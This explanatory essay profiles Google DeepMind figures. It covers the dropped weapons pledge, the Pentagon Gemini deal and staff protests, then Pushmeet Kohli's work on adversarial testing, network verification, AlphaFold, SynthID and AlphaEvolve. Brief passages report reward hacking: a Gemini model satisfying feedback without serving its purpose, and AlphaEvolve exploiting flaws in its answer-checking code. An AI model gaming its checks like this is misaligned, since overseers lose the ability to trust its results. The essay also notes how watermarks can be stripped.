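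The first part of her answer covers what DeepMind itself makes, but the employees had asked about what Google's customers do. Only the second part addresses that, and it relied on contract terms that Google may be unable to enforce. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company can see little of how governments use its cloud. By August, Google had done none of the three things in the letter, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. Google replied publicly that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory called that statement "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant.

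### What Google decided afterwards

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had adopted the pledge in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, announced the new principles in a post, where they argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. A year later, Google said it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

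Ibrahim's review group, the Council, judges projects against the AI Principles, so when Google deleted the pledge, the Council lost its clearest ground for refusing a weapons project. In 2022, DeepMind's own Operating Principles, which Ibrahim, Kavukcuoglu and Kohli set out in their AlphaFold post, listed weapons among the things it would not pursue. If DeepMind still holds to that list, it should say so.

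In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Fortune (2026) reported. Critics said the deal could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on those two uses, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

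The contract does not clearly break Ibrahim's promise as TIME reported it. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and if the Pentagon uses it to choose targets, Google can say that the Pentagon built that application. DeepMind would more clearly break the promise if its engineers adapted Gemini for such a task or helped to run it.

Her second assurance has held up much worse. It relied on Google's terms to prevent harmful uses, and the acceptable use policy at the time forbade violence that could cause death or injury. But a contract that allows any lawful use permits a great deal of violence, because much of what armies do is lawful. Google presumably also sees even less of what happens on a classified network than on its ordinary cloud.

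Ibrahim was only partly to blame for this, because Google wrote the principles and signed the contract, and a subsidiary's chief operating officer could not veto either. But she oversaw DeepMind's legal work and government relations, and knew that Google's cloud business sold to armed forces. She could have told staff in 2024 that DeepMind had no control over what Google sold or to whom. One employee had told TIME much the same that April: "this isn't really our decision any more."

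### The staff protest

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote publicly that the contract's restrictions were "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June 2026, citing the deal as the trigger. Turner had spent months arguing against it internally and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal.

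These protesters were probably a minority. Nolan found that many employees hardly noticed the contract, though for others it was "existential". Losing even a few safety researchers over it still harms a company, because they are the people it most needs when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

In May 2026 a group of DeepMind's London staff launched a bid for what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. Their campaign began with the removal of the weapons pledge in 2025, and the Pentagon deal finally prompted the bid. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which staff the union would represent. In August a Google spokesperson said that the process was at an early stage and that the company would keep negotiating in good faith.

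Winning recognition might not give the staff what they most want, a say over military contracts. Britain's statutory recognition process only requires an employer to bargain with the union over pay, hours and holidays, so Google would have to agree separately to give the union any say over those contracts.

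## Pushmeet Kohli: from proving networks reliable to AI for science

Ibrahim's council relied on people to judge whether a system was ready for release. Pushmeet Kohli hoped mathematics could do part of that job, and built a team at DeepMind that tried to prove neural networks would behave as their designers intended. He now leads the lab's science unit and is chief scientist of Google Cloud. His unit still builds systems around proofs and automatic checks, but these mostly apply to a network's output rather than to the network itself.

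### From Microsoft to DeepMind

Kohli studied computer science in India. While he was an undergraduate, his department nominated him for a Microsoft internship without telling him. He interned with a leading group in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. He then earned a doctorate at Oxford Brookes University on optimisation methods for computer vision. According to Caltech's *Pushmeet Kohli*, he spent ten years at Microsoft's laboratories in Seattle, Cambridge and Bangalore, and became director of research for its Cognition group.

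He joined DeepMind in 2017 and established its Safe and Reliable AI team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pushmeet Kohli*. His team worked on the machine learning systems of the day, while a separate team studied the safety of future AGI. By June 2019 he was running DeepMind's science programme as well. The programme grew into a unit covering biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which he still leads alongside his Google Cloud job, according to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*.

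### Looking for the worst case

The team set out its programme in March 2019 in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019). The paper defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, a precise statement of how the system must behave. Developers usually train a network on one set of examples and test it on another, which measures its average performance. Kohli's team wanted robustness, or acceptable behaviour even on the worst inputs. In one example, a network that correctly recognised a sloth became more than 99% confident that it was a race car after changes too small for a person to notice.

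The first of their three methods was adversarial testing, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried it on a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. From random starting positions, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Someone who ran 10,000 random trials would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

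The team trained a second network to predict which starting positions would make the humanoid fall, using data from earlier versions, which fell much more often. They then tested the finished version on the positions with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, they found a fall with about 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing, and in 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Training the second network took another 70 minutes.

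This is a large improvement, but it depends on the finished system failing in much the same way as its weaker predecessors. A search can also miss failures that exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A standard attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to make the network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limits that caused the network to classify it as a two.

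### A worked example of a proof

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range, was meant to close this gap. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) treated verification as a search for the largest possible violation of the specification. Finding that exactly is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so they calculated an upper bound on the violation instead. The network meets the specification if the bound is below zero, and may still meet it if the bound is above zero, though the method hasn't proved it.

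The simplest way to get such a bound is to track the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can take. For example, a network might have two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, each of which can move up or down by up to e. Its two hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The goal is to prove that h2 − h1 − 0.5 is always above zero.

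| | e = 0.05 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x1 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Range of x2 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Range of h1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Range of h2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Interval lower bound on h2 − h1 − 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| True minimum | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The interval method takes the smallest h2 and subtracts the largest h1. At e = 0.05 this gives 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.10, which proves the property. At e = 0.1 it gives −0.10, so the proof fails even though the property is true. It fails because the smallest h2 requires x1 to be 0.5 while the largest h1 requires it to be 0.7, and x1 can't be both. Since x1 never falls below x2 in this range, h2 − h1 equals 2 × x2, and the true minimum is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.10. The property holds for any e below 0.15, but the interval method can prove it only for e below 0.075.

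In a deep network, each layer adds its own slack to that of the layer before, so the final range may be too wide to prove anything. An exact method avoids this by tracking how the values depend on one another, but it may have to consider separately the cases where each ReLU passes its input on and where it outputs zero. With only 30 units that could be in either state, there are up to about a billion combinations, and the smallest network that Gowal and colleagues trained had thousands of hidden units.

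### Training networks that are easier to verify

The team's remaining method, robust training, trains a network to satisfy a specification as well as fit its examples. Gowal and colleagues penalised the network for the worst outputs that the interval calculation allowed. At first they allowed no variation in the inputs, then they gradually widened the permitted range. The network adapted so that the crude intervals became fairly accurate.

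They measured success by provable error, the share of test images for which they could not rule out a mistake. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and provable error fell from 19.32% with the best earlier method to 8.05%. For a network trained this way, intervals alone gave 8.21%, nearly the same result as the far slower solver used to obtain the 8.05% figure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, provable error fell from 78.22% to 67.96%, for much smaller changes to each pixel.

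ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph, was much harder. Even with shrunken images and changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, provable error was 93.87%. Error on unaltered images also rose, from 48.84% with ordinary training to 84.04%. This was the first proof of its kind on ImageNet to do better than guessing, but the classifier was too inaccurate to be useful.

Verification has improved since then but has not caught up with the networks that companies deploy. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of a 2021 talk by a member of Kohli's team, describes developing methods that are both precise and scalable as a continuing challenge. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still called verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner among the competition's 13 tools computes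 bounds that preserve some of the links between values and uses a search that splits hard problems into cases. It can also handle Transformers.

The competition's benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. Leading language models are thousands of times larger, and the properties that matter most in them are much harder to write down than a limit on pixel changes. Even a correct proof may not quite match the running system, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore had to tighten the rules on what counts as a valid counterexample.

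### Is reliability a separate problem?

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli rejected the idea that safety work takes away from the real work of making AI more capable. Someone driving one kilometre will probably arrive safely without a seatbelt, he said, but on a drive around the world the person wearing one is more likely to finish. He agreed when the interviewer compared AI to a bridge, where staying up is a basic part of the design.

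Kohli's technical argument was that developers now show a machine examples of what they want instead of telling it how to do a task, and examples are always an incomplete description. Researchers have always studied whether a system has learned the intended rule or only memorised its examples, so he saw robustness as part of the ordinary problem of machine learning and thought every practitioner should be working on it.

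This argument is persuasive for failures like the humanoid's fall, which make the product worse by anyone's standard. It is less persuasive about what companies will do, because a seatbelt protects the person who decides whether to wear it, while an AI company can impose much of the risk on others. In a short race to launch ahead of a rival, skipping some tests may even leave the company better off, as skipping the seatbelt usually does for a driver going one kilometre.

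A deeper objection is that a written specification can miss what people want, even if a system satisfies it completely. A video service could provably recommend whatever each viewer is most likely to finish and still leave its viewers worse off. The team's own research ran into a version of this problem. Most work on robust image classifiers considered only small changes to each pixel, so a network proved robust on a photograph could still misclassify it when it was rotated. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that many recent papers had questioned the practical value of that standard.

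Kohli largely accepted the objection. When asked whether safety could be formally verified, he replied that "you can only verify what you can specify" and called specification the more critical problem. He added that "a task is not a data set" and that examples alone are a poor way to teach. He wanted people to be able to describe tasks in human concepts that the machine shares, but admitted that how to check this was an open question. He also thought that ethicists, lawyers and communications staff had to help find out what people want.

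It's a good reply, but it weakens his claim that safety and good machine learning are the same problem. Even if an engineer builds exactly what a specification describes, someone must still decide whose wishes the specification reflects. The 2019 post proposed that systems should learn specifications from people's feedback. Developers now do this routinely with language models, but a model can learn to satisfy the feedback without serving its purpose, as happened in the training accident Google disclosed in its Gemini 4 Argon safety report.

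Kohli was vaguer about whether developers should hold back more capable systems until this work catches up. He said it depends on the context, and that safety-critical uses call for more caution than experiments. His seatbelt argument doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that developers will go ahead.

### AlphaFold

For the science programme, Kohli looked for problems that a doctoral student with standard tools could not solve but a large, dedicated team might. Predicting protein structure was one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding a single structure in the laboratory could take an entire doctorate. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence.

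AlphaFold's most important test was the 2020 competition, where entrants had to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An error of 0.96 ångströms is less than the width of a carbon atom, and at that accuracy, predictions for many proteins were about as useful as experiments.

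When DeepMind applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because some regions have no fixed shape. AlphaFold also predicts a mostly static structure, while proteins move and change shape as they work.

No one had proved anything about AlphaFold's network, and the competition measured average accuracy, the kind of evidence that the 2019 post called insufficient for high-stakes uses. That evidence was enough here because biologists can use AlphaFold's confidence scores to spot doubtful predictions and test important ones in the laboratory before relying on them, whereas passengers in an autonomous car can't check its decisions first.

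### SynthID

SynthID, another product of Kohli's unit, puts a hidden mark in AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them. Several members of his 2019 team, including Sven Gowal, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang, worked on the text version, which DeepMind described in Nature in October 2024.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among likely candidates. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to give each candidate a set of random-looking scores. It draws candidates in proportion to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament, in which the candidate with the higher score wins each match. The winner becomes the next token. A detector that has the key can recalculate the scores and check whether they are higher than expected by chance.

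A simplified version with one match shows why this works. Suppose every score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so ordinary text averages 0.5. If SynthID always picks the better of two different candidates, the average rises to 0.75, because both candidates score 0 only a quarter of the time. Over 200 tokens that means about 150 points instead of 100, a gap too large to be luck. But if the model gives one token all the probability, both candidates are the same and the average stays at 0.5.

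DeepMind compared nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, some with the mark and some without. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by no more than 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the mark does not noticeably harm the answers, but most users never rate a response, so the test could have missed subtle changes.

SynthID's watermark is weaker in short texts and in factual answers, where the model has few choices of wording. Thorough rewriting or translation can remove much of it, and attackers may learn to erase or forge it. It also cannot identify text from a model whose developer didn't use it, and anyone running an open model can switch it off. SynthID is useful for finding Google's own output when nobody has tried hard to disguise it, but a negative result is not evidence that a person wrote the text. Google now offers broader tools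 for tracing how content was made and edited, which Kohli features on his Google profile page.

### Checking the answer instead of the network

AlphaProof came closer to Kohli's original interest in proof. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variations and practised on them before answering.

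At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, according to Google Research. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, equal to a silver medal and one point short of gold. It took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get nine hours in all.

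No one has to trust the network, because Lean rejects every bad proof AlphaProof produces. This avoids the scaling problem in the interval example, since checking a finished proof is usually far easier than proving how a huge network will behave on every input. But Kohli's remark about specification still applies, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistake there could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong theorem.

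AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025, extended the approach to computer programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, cutting training time by 1%.

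Some of these evaluators are much more reliable than others. Anyone can confirm the matrix result with algebra, but a scheduling rule that does well on past workloads may do worse on new ones. The mathematician Terence Tao, who used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, reported in November 2025 that it was very good at exploiting flaws in the code meant to check its answers. A search this powerful needs a more careful specification, because it will find mistakes that a human programmer would not think to exploit.

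### What became of the 2019 programme

CERN's *Kohli, Pushmeet*, a profile from his time as head of AI for science, describes him as also leading research on safe, reliable and trustworthy AI. Some of his team moved with him to the newer projects, and Huang worked on both SynthID and AlphaEvolve. Kohli and his colleagues also kept the habit of stating what counts as correct and letting a machine check it.

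The team's original aim mostly did not carry over into later work. In 2019 the team wanted to guarantee how a network would behave across all the inputs in a given range before anyone deployed it. AlphaProof provides guarantees only for individual proofs, and SynthID helps establish where a text came from but doesn't make it more accurate or safe. Google DeepMind was not among the organisations behind the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition. It could be doing such work without entering, but it no longer appears to lead a field that Kohli's team helped build.

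For mathematics, checking a network's output is better than proving the network reliable, since a correct proof is just as useful if it comes from an unreliable network. But there is no equivalent of Lean for checking a chatbot's medical advice or the actions of an agent using someone's email account, and some mistakes cause harm before anyone can check them. Google's safety reports on Gemini rely on testing for these risks, so adversarial testing is the part of Kohli's programme most relevant to the company's main products, although his team warned in 2019 that testing could never provide a guarantee.

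His unit also helps make those products more powerful. SXSW London's *Pushmeet Kohli* credits it with developing SynthID "to enable safe AI deployments" and AlphaEvolve "to accelerate AI research". When AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, its evaluator could check that the new code was fast and gave the right numbers, but not whether the resulting model was safe.
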